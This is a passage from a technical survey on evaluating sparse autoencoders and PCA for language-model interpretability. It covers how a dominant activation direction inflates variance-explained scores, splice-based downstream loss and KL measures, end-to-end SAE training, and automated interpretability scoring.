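The total formula weights every direction by its variance. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction has nearly all the variance, so a decomposition can explain over 99% of the total variance while reconstructing the other directions badly. This is why Delisle and Tan left that direction out when they compared SAEs with PCA.

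### Massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that a few entries in a language model's activation vectors are thousands of times larger than the rest. They call each of these entries a massive activation, so "activation" in their term means a single number, not the whole vector. In one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry has a magnitude of about 2,600, while the median magnitude is 0.2. The massive entries occur in only two coordinates of the vector, and only on the first token and the first full stop or line break.

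*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces these values to one or two early blocks of the network, which add them to the residual stream. The values stay there until a late block cancels them by adding values of the opposite sign. Their ratios to each other are nearly the same across the affected tokens, so these tokens all lie far from the origin in nearly the same direction.

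A few tokens with very large activations can dominate the variance. Suppose 1% of tokens lie in one direction from the mean of the other tokens, 60 times as far from it as those tokens typically are. The variance along that direction is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 60² ≈ 36 times the variance of the other tokens, or about 97% of the total. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo et al., 2025) proves a related bound for activations without the mean subtracted. If one token's squared length is c times the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, the leading direction holds at least c/(c + 1) of the total squared length.

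In the middle layers of ten language models, Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component, called the dominant direction below, holds 70 to 99.9% of the variance. In Pythia-160M, its share is 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. In untrained copies of this model, the share never exceeds about 5%, so the model acquires the dominant direction during training.

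### Splitting the score in two

Let v be the dominant direction, with length 1. We can split each error x − x̂ into a part along v and a part perpendicular to it. The two parts are orthogonal, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error. The same is true of x − μ, the activation's distance from the mean. Summing over tokens gives

total FVU = (error along v + error outside v) / total variance.

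If w is the share of the variance along v, the variance along v is w times the total and the variance outside it is (1 − w) times the total. Therefore

total FVU = w × (FVU along v) + (1 − w) × (FVU outside v).

When a method reconstructs the dominant direction almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero, and

FVU outside v ≈ total FVU / (1 − w).

The total score then understates the error outside the dominant direction by a factor of 1/(1 − w), which is 10 when w is 0.9 and 1,000 when w is 0.999.

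Delisle and Tan tested this approximation on nine models. They scored three to five SAEs per model on 200,000 held-out tokens from Wikipedia. The approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in every model. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Variance along the dominant direction | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |
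| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.67% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 2.04% | 11.3% | 5.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 892 |

The SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the total variance, the most of the nine models. They also leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, the largest share of any model. Gemma-2-9B's SAEs explain the least total variance, but outside the dominant direction they explain a larger share than those for Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen-2.5-7B.

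The length of the test passages can also change the total score, because longer passages contain fewer first tokens per thousand tokens. Delisle and Tan scored a public SAE for Pythia-160M on passages of 128 and 2,049 tokens. With the longer passages, w fell from 88% to 33%, and the total variance unexplained rose from 2.4% to 11.9%. Outside the dominant direction, the SAE did slightly better on the longer passages, with 17.8% of the variance unexplained compared with 19.4% on the shorter ones.

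### How a large gap comes to look like a tie

In GPT-2, w is about 0.97. The table shows the results of the earlier comparison at 64 active components, converted to total variance explained by assuming that every method reconstructs the dominant direction perfectly.

| Method | Unexplained outside the direction | Total unexplained | Total explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed PCA | 0.545 | 0.016 | 98.4% |
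| Adaptive PCA | 0.362 | 0.011 | 98.9% |
| SAE | 0.141 | 0.004 | 99.6% |

Fixed PCA explains 98.4% of the total variance and the SAE explains 99.6%, but they differ by 40 percentage points on the variance outside the dominant direction. The dominant direction alone would score 97%, so the other 64 principal components account for only 1.4 points of PCA's score. A reader who saw only the totals could reasonably conclude that PCA is good enough.

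Fixed PCA leaves almost four times as much unexplained as the SAE on either measure, so reporting FVU instead of variance explained would make the difference easier to see. But this comparison works only if both methods reconstruct the dominant direction equally well. Suppose a new method leaves 0.10 of the variance outside that direction unexplained, which is better than the SAE, but misses 1% of the variance along it. Its total FVU is 0.97 × 0.01 + 0.03 × 0.10 ≈ 0.013, which is worse than adaptive PCA's.

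### Correcting the score

The simplest remedy is to report w and the FVU outside the dominant direction alongside the total FVU. This requires no retraining and also works for public SAEs. Delisle and Tan estimated the direction from only 50,000 activations when training their own SAEs.

Another option is to leave out the tokens that cause the problem. Delisle and Tan refitted the first principal component without certain tokens, using passages of up to 128 tokens. The next table shows how much variance it then held.

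| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first position is enough for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-2 but not for Pythia-1.4B or Qwen-2.5-7B. Even in Llama, it works only with the usual beginning-of-text token; without it, the first component still holds 91% of the variance after the first position is dropped. Karvonen and colleagues' practice of leaving out special tokens therefore helps in some models but not all.

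Filtering by activation length removes extreme tokens wherever they occur. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, removing the 0.8% of tokens with the longest activations reduces w from 99.7% to 2.9%. But an SAE trained only on the remaining tokens can fail badly on those excluded from training. When Delisle and Tan trained GPT-2 SAEs this way and scored them on all tokens, the total FVU was 3.5, far worse than always returning the mean.

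Normalising each token's activation to the same length also stops a few tokens from dominating. OpenAI's public GPT-2 SAEs do this before encoding. For one of these SAEs, the FVU outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the total FVU when both are measured on the original activations, but 1.03 times when both are measured on the normalised ones. But like any per-token scaling, this changes how much each token counts.

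Normalisation helps the SAE itself less. In GPT-2, training the SAE on activations scaled to equal length barely changed the error outside the dominant direction, measured after Delisle and Tan had undone the scaling. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a version of normalisation that also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries raised the FVU outside the direction from 0.32 to 0.47.

### Removing the direction before training

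Delisle and Tan prefer to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards, as they do in their comparison with PCA. This method, which they call bypass, changes the SAE as well as the score.

A standard TopK SAE usually builds the dominant direction out of many components that each point only partly along it. For example, (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) add up to (1, 0) because their second entries cancel. Many other pairs would work equally well, and TopK limits the number of active components but not the size of their weights. The SAEs had 38 to 106 such components, and different training runs found different sets. On the tokens with the longest activations in GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active components pointed at least partly along the dominant direction. On ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 but 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B.

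Bypass frees these components for other uses. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other eight models. In Qwen, this error fell by 88% on the longest 2% of activations and by 15% on the rest. Bypass also reduced the damage to the model's predictions by 44% in Qwen and by 1 to 11% in the other models.

Part of the improvement comes from storing an extra weight, the one on the dominant direction, in addition to the SAE's 64 weights. With 63 components plus that weight, the SAEs kept 99% of the improvement in Qwen and 68 to 80% in three other models. A fair comparison should count the extra weight for every method. PCA gains nothing from bypass, because removing its first component doesn't change the later ones.

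Bypass also changes which components seem important. If the SAE uses two components that cancel each other outside the dominant direction, deleting one creates an error there. In GPT-2, deleting one of the 50 most important components of a standard SAE raised the model's loss by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.014 for an SAE trained with bypass.

### The model needs the direction

The main objection to leaving the dominant direction out of the score is that the model depends on it. When Delisle and Tan set every token's position along this direction to the average, the loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.93 to 4.73 in GPT-2. Doing the same with random directions changed the loss by less than 0.01 in these models. A method that fails to reconstruct the dominant direction could therefore badly damage the model's predictions and still score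 well on FVU measured outside that direction.

The model may need very little information from the direction that holds most of the variance. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, replacing each token's value along that direction with the average for its position in the text hardly changed the loss. Sun, Chen and colleagues found something similar in LLaMA2-7B. Setting four massive entries to zero reduced average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%, while setting them to their usual values made almost no difference. In these models, a dictionary must reconstruct the direction, but doing so is easy and therefore little evidence of the dictionary's quality. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the loss still rose to 4.44 with position averages.

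It is therefore best to report the error along the dominant direction separately, or to restore that direction exactly for every method. Some future models may not need this correction, because Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that changing how a model normalises its activations can suppress massive activations without worsening its language modelling.

### Giving every direction equal variance

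Whitening, which ICA often uses as a first step, reduces the dominance of high-variance directions more strongly. It rotates the activations onto their principal components and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. After decoding, one reverses the transformation.

Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with and without whitening. They measured how accurately a classifier could detect a concept from a single component.

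| SAE design | Variance explained | With whitening | Classifier accuracy | With whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.3% | 77.2% | 75.7% | 81.2% |
| TopK | 83.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 80.9% |

Whitening made reconstruction worse but improved the classifiers by more than five percentage points. The TopK result is the cleaner test because each pair of SAEs had the same target L0, while the ReLU pairs had the same penalty setting, which can produce different L0 values. Scores on two tests of whether components separate concepts improved greatly for ReLU, but neither changed significantly for TopK.

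Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction suffers because whitening gives noisy directions as much importance as the others. Removing the dominant direction probably doesn't fully explain the classifiers' improvement. In Delisle and Tan's experiments, bypass changed the average accuracy of single-component classifiers by between −2.6 and +1.8 points, depending on the model, although their classification tasks differed from Sarawatula and Klindt's.

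The choice of score can also determine whether whitening looks better or worse than a standard SAE. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan found that whitening reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39%, slightly more than bypass did with the same number of weights. But the total error was 2.4 times that of the standard SAE, because whitening reconstructed the dominant direction less accurately.

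Scoring methods on whitened activations would put fixed PCA at a severe disadvantage. Whitening gives all directions equal variance, so any 64 of GPT-2's 768 components would explain 64/768, or about 8%, of the variance. Whitening may still be a good way to train an SAE, but the comparison with PCA should use the original activations, with the dominant direction scored separately.

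## Reconstruction error against the model's own loss

Squared error weights errors of the same size equally in every direction, but an error in one direction may strongly affect a language model's later layers while an error in another has no effect. A more direct test is to replace the model's activations with the reconstruction and measure how much its loss increases. Methods can rank differently on the two measures, even at equal L0.

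### The splice test

The downstream loss measures how well the model predicts each next token in a text when a reconstruction replaces every token's activation at the chosen layer and the remaining layers run as usual. It is usually cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Delisle and Tan call its increase over the intact model's loss the splice cost. In GPT-2, their SAE with 64 active components raises the loss from 3.96 to 4.04, so the geometric mean of the correct token's probability falls by about 8%.

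Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it can stay the same even when the other probabilities change a lot. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the spliced model gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the first token is correct, the loss is 0.69 in both cases. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions and is zero only if they are identical. It is the sum of p ln(p/q) over all tokens, where p is the original probability and q is the new one. In this example it is 0.42.

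A perfect reconstruction passes either version of the test, so splicing in the model's own neurons or PCA with all its components does not increase the loss. Even when the test replaces squared error as the score, a fair comparison therefore still needs to match L0 and width.

### Equal squared error, unequal damage

Suppose an activation is (3, 2), and the later layers use only its first coordinate, a, to give the correct word a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The loss with the original activation is 0.049. One method reconstructs the activation as (2, 2) and another as (3, 1). Both have a squared error of 1, but the first raises the loss to 0.127 while the second leaves it unchanged. A third reconstruction, (3, −3), also leaves the loss unchanged, although its squared error is 25.

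In general, let δ be the error x̂ − x and g the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. For small errors, the change in loss is approximately g·δ, as the research log *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* points out. The KL divergence has no such first-order term, because it is already at its minimum when δ is zero. For small errors it is approximately

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ,

where F is a matrix (the Fisher information) that measures how strongly the predictions react to each direction. Squared error would rank reconstructions the same way only if F were a multiple of the identity matrix, meaning that the model is equally sensitive to every direction.

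Delisle and Tan's measurements show that the two scores can be only loosely related. The first two numeric columns repeat their FVU results, and the last gives the increase in loss from splicing in one SAE per model.

| Model | Total variance unexplained | Unexplained outside the dominant direction | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.67% | 20.8% | 0.089 |
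| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Pythia-70M | 2.04% | 11.3% | 0.176 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has by far the lowest total error but a higher splice cost than Gemma-2-2B. Measuring error without the dominant direction explains this mismatch, but it doesn't explain Pythia-70M, which has the lowest error outside that direction and the highest splice cost in the table. Models differ in their sensitivity to errors, so comparisons between models are weak evidence.

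Comparisons within one model are more informative. In Pythia-1.4B, bypass (training without the dominant direction) lowered the FVU outside that direction by only 1.6% but lowered the splice cost by 10.4%. One possible reason is that nearly half of the improvement in squared error came from the 3% of tokens with the largest activation norms, and later tokens often attend heavily to those tokens.

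The research log reports a similar mismatch in Pythia-70M with 8 active components. Training an SAE on 50 million tokens instead of 10 million reduced the unexplained variance from 19% to 14%, but halved the loss increase, from 66% to 33% of the intact loss. The log's main claim is that SAEs for a larger model can explain more variance and still raise the loss more. At the same L0, the SAE for Pythia-410M explained 96% of the variance and raised the loss by 77%, while the one for Pythia-70M explained 81% and raised it by 66%. But the confidence intervals for the loss overlap. With 32 active components, the larger model's SAE raised the loss less than the smaller model's once both had trained on ten times as many tokens, so short training probably explains part of the result.

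### Loss recovered and its reference point

A loss increase of 0.1 may be small in one layer and large in another, so many papers rescale it. Karvonen and colleagues use

loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H),

where H is the intact loss, H* is the downstream loss, and H₀ is the loss after setting the activation to zero. Suppose the intact loss is 3.0, the reconstruction raises it to 3.3, and setting the activation to zero raises it to 12. Loss recovered is then (12 − 3.3)/(12 − 3.0) = 96.7%.

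One can also replace the activation with its mean over many tokens, which usually does less damage. If the mean gives a loss of 7, the same reconstruction recovers (7 − 3.3)/(7 − 3.0) = 92.5%. The research log instead divides the increase in loss by the intact loss, which would give 1 − 0.3/3.0 = 90%.

The choice of reference cannot change the ranking of methods at a single site (one place in one model, tested on the same text), because the share of the loss not recovered is (H* − H)/(H₀ − H) and the denominator is the same for every method. But it can change how large the gap between methods looks. A second method with a downstream loss of 3.6 recovers 93.3% with the zero reference and 85% with the mean reference, so it trails the first by 3.3 and 7.5 points respectively.

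Rankings based on averages over several sites can depend on the choice of reference. Suppose the two references are 9 and 4 above the intact loss at site 1, as before, and both 1 above it at site 2.

| Method | Loss increase, site 1 | Loss increase, site 2 | Average recovered, zero reference | Average recovered, mean reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.10 | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.05 | 94.2% | 90.0% |

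A does better with the mean reference, but B does better with the zero reference because the large denominator at site 1 makes B's poor result there count for little.

In an online discussion of the gated SAE paper by Rajamanoharan and colleagues, a commenter objected that setting the activation to zero destroys the model's predictions, so recovering 90% of the loss may not mean much. The commenter guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss by the same measure. One of the paper's authors agreed that the mean is a better reference than zero, especially in the residual stream, but replied that the choice only rescales a comparison between gated and ordinary SAEs. Another said that they had used zero mainly for continuity with earlier work, and that using the mean requires specifying which data it comes from. The revised paper gives the raw losses so that readers can rescale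 them.

The commenter preferred to estimate how much less compute it would take to train a model that predicts as badly as the spliced one. This is easier to interpret than a percentage, but it requires knowing how loss falls with compute for that family of models. Another commenter said from memory that a loss increase of 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-410M. If that is right, the reconstruction in the example, which recovers 96.7% of the loss, worsens the model's predictions about as much as switching to a model with one seventh of the parameters.

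Massive activations can also make a high score easy to get. Because Qwen-2.5-7B depends so heavily on its dominant direction, much of the damage at either reference point may come from losing that one direction. A method could then recover a large share of the loss by reconstructing that direction well and little else. Publishing the intact, spliced and reference losses together takes no extra work and lets readers check whether this has happened.

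### Errors compared with random errors of the same size

In 2024, the interpretability researcher Wes Gurnee tested whether SAE errors change a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. For each token, he replaced GPT-2's activation with either its SAE reconstruction or a random point at the same distance from the activation. He then compared the resulting predictions with the original ones over two million tokens. In the residual stream, the SAE reconstructions raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points, depending on the layer.

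Gurnee found that the gap remained when he replaced only one token in each passage, so it does not come from errors building up across tokens. He also ruled out shrinkage, the tendency of SAEs with a sparsity penalty to produce reconstructions that are too short. For SAEs trained on the outputs of attention heads, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. At many tokens the reconstruction was about as harmful as a random error, but at others it was far worse.

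This seemed to show that SAEs make systematic errors in directions that matter to the model, but random errors may be too mild a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A random error spreads evenly over all 768 dimensions, so most of it falls in directions where activations hardly vary, and the model may barely use those directions.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, used more realistic random errors. They took the difference between two unrelated activations, scaled it to the size of the SAE's error, and added it to the original activation. Earlier work had moved each activation towards another one, which does extra damage because it partly subtracts the original activation. They also tried their method with artificial activations that had the same mean and covariance as real ones. The two versions had almost the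 same effect, and both changed the model's predictions more than evenly spread errors did.

With these baselines, the damage from SAE errors no longer looked unusually high. At layer 6, SAEs with a range of L0 values raised the divergence about as much as the artificial version did. Results at other layers varied considerably, and Lee and Heimersheim say the reason is still unclear. Engels and colleagues later wrote that the effect disappears under the new baseline, but that claim is stronger than the evidence supports.

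Squared error is still a useful guide when the methods make similar kinds of errors. Engels and colleagues split SAE errors into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder, and found that both raised the loss in proportion to their size. But Lee and Heimersheim found that errors of the same length changed the model's predictions more when they pointed in the directions produced by standard SAEs with a lower L0. Even two SAEs of the same design can therefore have equal squared error but raise the loss by different amounts when their reconstructions are spliced into the model.

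### Training on the model's output

The clearest reversal between the two scores comes from Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*. They kept the model's weights fixed, spliced the SAE's reconstruction into the model, and trained the SAE to minimise the KL divergence from the model's original predictions, plus a sparsity penalty. The loss for these end-to-end SAEs contains no reconstruction error. A second version also penalises squared error in the activations of all later layers, but not in the layer where the SAE sits.

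The table shows results for layer 6 of GPT-2. All the SAEs started with 46,080 components, and the table gives the number still active after training.

| SAE | L0 | Live components | Loss increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Standard, sparser | 42.8 | 21,000 | 0.228 |
| End-to-end | 39.7 | 25,000 | 0.099 |
| End-to-end, sparser | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end, with later-layer error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

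At an L0 of about 40, the end-to-end SAE raised the loss less than half as much as the standard SAE. At equal loss, it needed 27.5 active components, while the standard SAE needed 69.4. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, but training the standard SAE on twice as much data, or with a wider dictionary, did not noticeably improve its results.

The order reverses on squared error, where the standard SAE does better than the end-to-end SAEs. Excluding the first token of each text, the sparser end-to-end SAE's reconstructions are on average only 31% as long as the original activations. Even if they pointed in exactly the right direction, their squared error would average at least 48% of the activation's squared length. The standard SAE's reconstructions are 92% as long as the originals. The short reconstructions do little damage because GPT-2 rescales each activation to a standard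 size before a later layer uses it. Rescaling the reconstructions before scoring them greatly increases the variance the end-to-end SAEs explain, but the standard SAE still explains more.

Braun and colleagues also found a direction in GPT-2 that resembles the ignored coordinate in the earlier example. Before layer 10, the first principal component nearly matches the direction of the massive activations on the first token. When they replaced the value along this direction on all other tokens with the value from an unrelated text, the KL divergence was only 0.01, the lowest among the first 30 components. The standard SAE reconstructs this direction faithfully and has a cluster of 593 components that point partly away from it. The SAE trained with later-layer error has only 2 components in that region. It reconstructs the direction almost perfectly on the first token, but on the other tokens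 its values have a correlation of only 0.26 with the true ones. This lowers its variance explained, although GPT-2 hardly uses the values on those tokens.

Even when splicing in the reconstruction barely raises the model's loss, the later layers might be reaching the same predictions in a different way. The components would then describe a computation that the intact model does not perform. The pure end-to-end SAEs show signs of this, because they change later layers' activations much more than standard SAEs do. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random seeds also learned quite different components. Adding the later-layer error to the training objective largely fixed both problems and kept most of the improvement in the model's loss.

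Later work suggests that most of the improvement doesn't require end-to-end training from the start. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trained SAEs on squared error for 475 million tokens, then on a mixture of KL divergence and squared error for the last 25 million. This final stage generally reduced the loss increase by 20 to 50%. In Gemma-2-2B, the result matched or beat full end-to-end training at L0 values of 40, 80 and 160, but not at 20. Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs differ slightly from Braun and colleagues' because they kept squared error in their loss.

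A small rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights captured more than half of the gain from the final stage. Karvonen concludes that much of the excess loss in standard SAEs comes from a simple, easily fixed error. If so, a large difference in the loss that two SAEs add when spliced into the model may be weak evidence about the quality of their components. Conversely, Karvonen's end-to-end SAEs had about the same downstream loss as the others but did clearly worse on several SAEBench tests of whether components separate concepts.

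Lee and Heimersheim tested the components of Braun and colleagues' SAEs one at a time, by adding each component's direction to activations where it was not active. They expected the end-to-end components to affect the model's predictions more, because end-to-end training targets what affects the model's output. At an L0 of about 30, the pure end-to-end components had the least effect of the three kinds. Lee and Heimersheim suggest that this is because these components are spread more evenly over all directions, and they caution that comparing the SAEs at equal L0 may not be appropriate.

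### PCA and clustering on downstream loss

Few published comparisons from 2025 and 2026 seem to score PCA or clustering on downstream loss at a matched L0. Delisle and Tan come close, but they report the increase in loss from splicing in the reconstruction only for SAEs. For PCA, they report only FVU. The PCA baseline in SAEBench keeps every component, so splicing in its reconstruction does not increase the loss. Heimersheim did not measure downstream loss for k-means.

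We can make a rough guess for GPT-2 if we assume that the increase in loss is proportional to squared error outside the dominant direction. The SAE leaves 0.141 of the variance outside that direction unexplained and raises the loss by 0.081. Fixed PCA with 64 components leaves 0.545 unexplained, so it would raise the loss by about 0.31, and adaptive PCA would raise it by about 0.21.

The assumption could be wrong either way. Fixed PCA makes all of its errors in the directions with the least variance. Evenly spread random errors also fall mostly in such directions and do relatively little damage, so PCA may do better than its squared error suggests. But PCA's errors, unlike random ones, remove part of the original activation, and Lee and Heimersheim found that errors which subtract the original activation do more damage than others of the same length. The low-variance directions may also contain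 rare features that the model needs.

Clustering may do worse on this test, because the later layers receive only a token's cluster, plus whatever attention brings in from other tokens. Braun and colleagues mention related work by Tamkin and colleagues, who replaced activations using a codebook, a fixed list of vectors somewhat like cluster centres. They had to train the language model along with the codebook to get adequate performance. This suggests, though only indirectly, that k-means would do badly in a model that stays fixed.

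Measuring these increases in loss from splicing would take little compute, since it needs only one run of the model for each method and no new training. The runs should use the same text, treat the first token in the same way and restore the dominant direction for every method.

### When a method trains on the score

PCA and standard SAEs both minimise squared error, so comparing them on squared error is fair in this respect. An end-to-end SAE instead minimises the divergence from the model's predictions. If it beats PCA on downstream loss, the reason could be the sparse dictionary or just the training objective. If PCA beats it on variance explained, the result is equally inconclusive, because the end-to-end SAE wasn't trained to explain variance.

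Braun and colleagues anticipate the objection that a measure stops being useful once people optimise it. They argue that an explanation of a network should account for as much of its performance as possible, so training should target this directly. That is a good reason to train end-to-end, but it doesn't make downstream loss a neutral score for comparing end-to-end SAEs with other methods. Karvonen adds that current tests of components may be biased toward those that are neatly separated and easy to describe, while a network's actual representations may be more tangled. End-to-end SAEs could therefore be more faithful to the network and still score lower on these tests.

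Giving every method the same short training on the model's predictions would reduce the advantage. Karvonen found that a small linear layer, added after a finished SAE and trained this way, achieved about 60% of the gain from fine-tuning the whole SAE. The same layer could be added to PCA, where it would change the directions used for reconstruction but leave the code alone, and to k-means, where it would move the cluster centres. If the SAE's lead on downstream loss then disappeared, that lead probably came from the training objective.

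Another way is to match the methods on one score and compare them on the other. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with SAEs in GPT-2. It adds a training term that preserves the information simple predictors can recover when refitted on the reconstructions. It gives this term the smallest weight that improves the refitted predictors' score by at least 10% while keeping the squared error within 1% of that of a paired SAE trained on squared error alone. Better reconstruction therefore cannot explain the improvement. The paper also warns that the model's own later layers, which are not refitted, may be unable to use the preserved information, so the splice test is still necessary.

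## Automated interpretability scores

Reconstruction error and downstream loss measure a decomposition as a whole, so a method can score perfectly on both even if its components are hard to understand, as the model's own neurons often are. The autointerp score is computed for individual components, and measures how well a language model can predict where a component is active from a written description of it.

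### How the score is computed

Cunningham and colleagues adapted a procedure that earlier researchers had built for neurons. For each component they

1. measured the weight on every token of 50,000 text fragments, each 64 tokens long, and rescaled the weights to whole numbers from 0 to 10;
2. showed GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest weights and asked for a description;
3. gave GPT-3.5 the description and asked it to predict the weight on each token of ten other fragments, five with very high weights and five random;
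4. took the correlation between the predicted and actual weights as the score.

The first five components of one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second as "actions performed by a subject or object" and the third as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it.

Predicting a number for every token, which researchers call simulation, takes a lot of compute. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen et al., 2024) replaces it with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scoring model is given a 32-token passage and predicts whether the component is active anywhere in it. In fuzzing, the model is given a passage with some tokens marked and predicts whether the component is active on those tokens. With equal numbers of active and inactive examples, random guessing scores 0.5 on either task.

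The same description can score well on one task and badly on another. One component in Gemma-2-9B responds to web addresses that contain a query. Its description scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because simulation also requires predicting which parts of the address activate the component. Across 800 descriptions, simulation scores had a correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same task.

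The models that write and score the descriptions should also be the same for every method. When Paulo and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model write the descriptions instead of the 70-billion-parameter one, the median fuzzing score fell from 0.76 to 0.70. That drop is twice the difference they found between SAEs with 16,000 and 131,000 components.

### Which components to score

Scoring every component is impractical, so researchers score a random sample and average the results. This gives each component the same weight, however often it is active. That hardly matters for PCA, since all its components are active on nearly every token. In an SAE, some components are active far more often than others, so someone looking at the components active on one token mostly sees the frequent ones. If those are harder to understand, the unweighted average overstates how easy it is to understand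 the SAE's components on a typical token.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies SAEs for a model of biomolecular structure, and finds that almost no component in a high-frequency band was clearly interpretable. An earlier version of the experiment compared stable and unstable components of the same frequency, and found no difference because the matching had put both groups in that band. Matching SAE components to principal components by frequency would cause the same problem, because it would select only the SAE components that activate most often.

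A component that is very rarely active may provide too few examples to describe it. Cunningham and colleagues skip any component whose weight varies in fewer than 20 of the 50,000 fragments. A filter like this can remove much of an SAE but never removes a principal component. In the Gemma-2-9B SAEs with 131,000 components, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30% were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, and 15% were never active. If a filter dropped that 30% and the remaining components averaged 0.76, counting the dropped ones at chance, about 0.51, would lower the average to 0.69.

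Giving dropped components a chance-level score may be too harsh, since a rare component can be clear. The number of dropped components also depends on the text. With passages of 1,024 tokens instead of 256, only 5% of the same components were never active. The simplest solution is to publish the average score together with the share of components the filter removed.

### When a dense component counts as active

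An SAE component is active wherever its weight isn't zero. By that rule, a principal component would be active on practically every token, so detection needs a threshold. Even if only positive weights count, a component that is active on half of all tokens will be active in nearly every 32-token passage, which leaves almost no inactive passages for the detection test.

The threshold determines how sparse the component looks. If the weights follow a normal distribution, a threshold of zero makes the component active on 50% of tokens. A threshold of 2.04 standard deviations makes it active on 2.1%, which is the average for an SAE with 64 of 3,072 components active.

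One can also keep the K largest weights on each token, as adaptive PCA does. This matches the average frequency but not how activity is spread across components. The leading components vary most, so they are among the K largest on most tokens, while the last components rarely are. Dividing each weight by its standard deviation before ranking would spread the activity more evenly, but the selected components would then reconstruct the activation less well.

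A fair comparison also needs a rule for handling positive and negative weights. Suppose a direction has large positive weights on French text and large negative ones on computer code. Setting negative weights to zero, as Cunningham and colleagues did for neurons and random directions, discards the code half. Ranking examples by absolute value mixes the two, so one description has to cover both French and code. The fairest option is probably to score the positive and negative halves as separate components. *ICA Lens* has human annotators inspect both signs when needed.

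### Strong examples or examples of every strength

A component's strongest examples are usually the easiest to understand. Paulo and colleagues tested descriptions on 100 inactive examples and 100 active ones, with ten active examples from each tenth of the component's range of strengths. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples had a median fuzzing score of 0.73, compared with 0.77 for those written from examples of every strength. The narrower descriptions produced fewer false positives on inactive text but missed more weak activations.

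Describing a component from its strongest examples instead of random ones can raise or lower its detection score. For a component that responds to buffers and similar words, the description based on the strongest examples scored 0.74, and the description based on random examples scored 0.93. For another component, the strongest examples were clearly about food, and the description based on them scored 0.89. Random examples led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54.

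Testing only on the strongest examples probably favors dense methods. The far end of a principal component may be coherent even if its moderate weights, which occur on a large share of all tokens, follow no pattern. Testing at every strength reveals this lack of pattern. It also lowers SAE scores, since weak SAE activations are harder to explain too, but much less of an SAE component's activity lies close to zero.

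### Random or similar contrast examples

The inactive examples are usually random passages, which makes the test easy for narrow components. Cunningham and colleagues found several components in one SAE that respond to apostrophes, including one for contexts like "I'll" and another for those like "don't." Most random passages contain neither, so the description "apostrophes" would score well for both components even though it doesn't distinguish them. This raises scores most for wide dictionaries with many split components.

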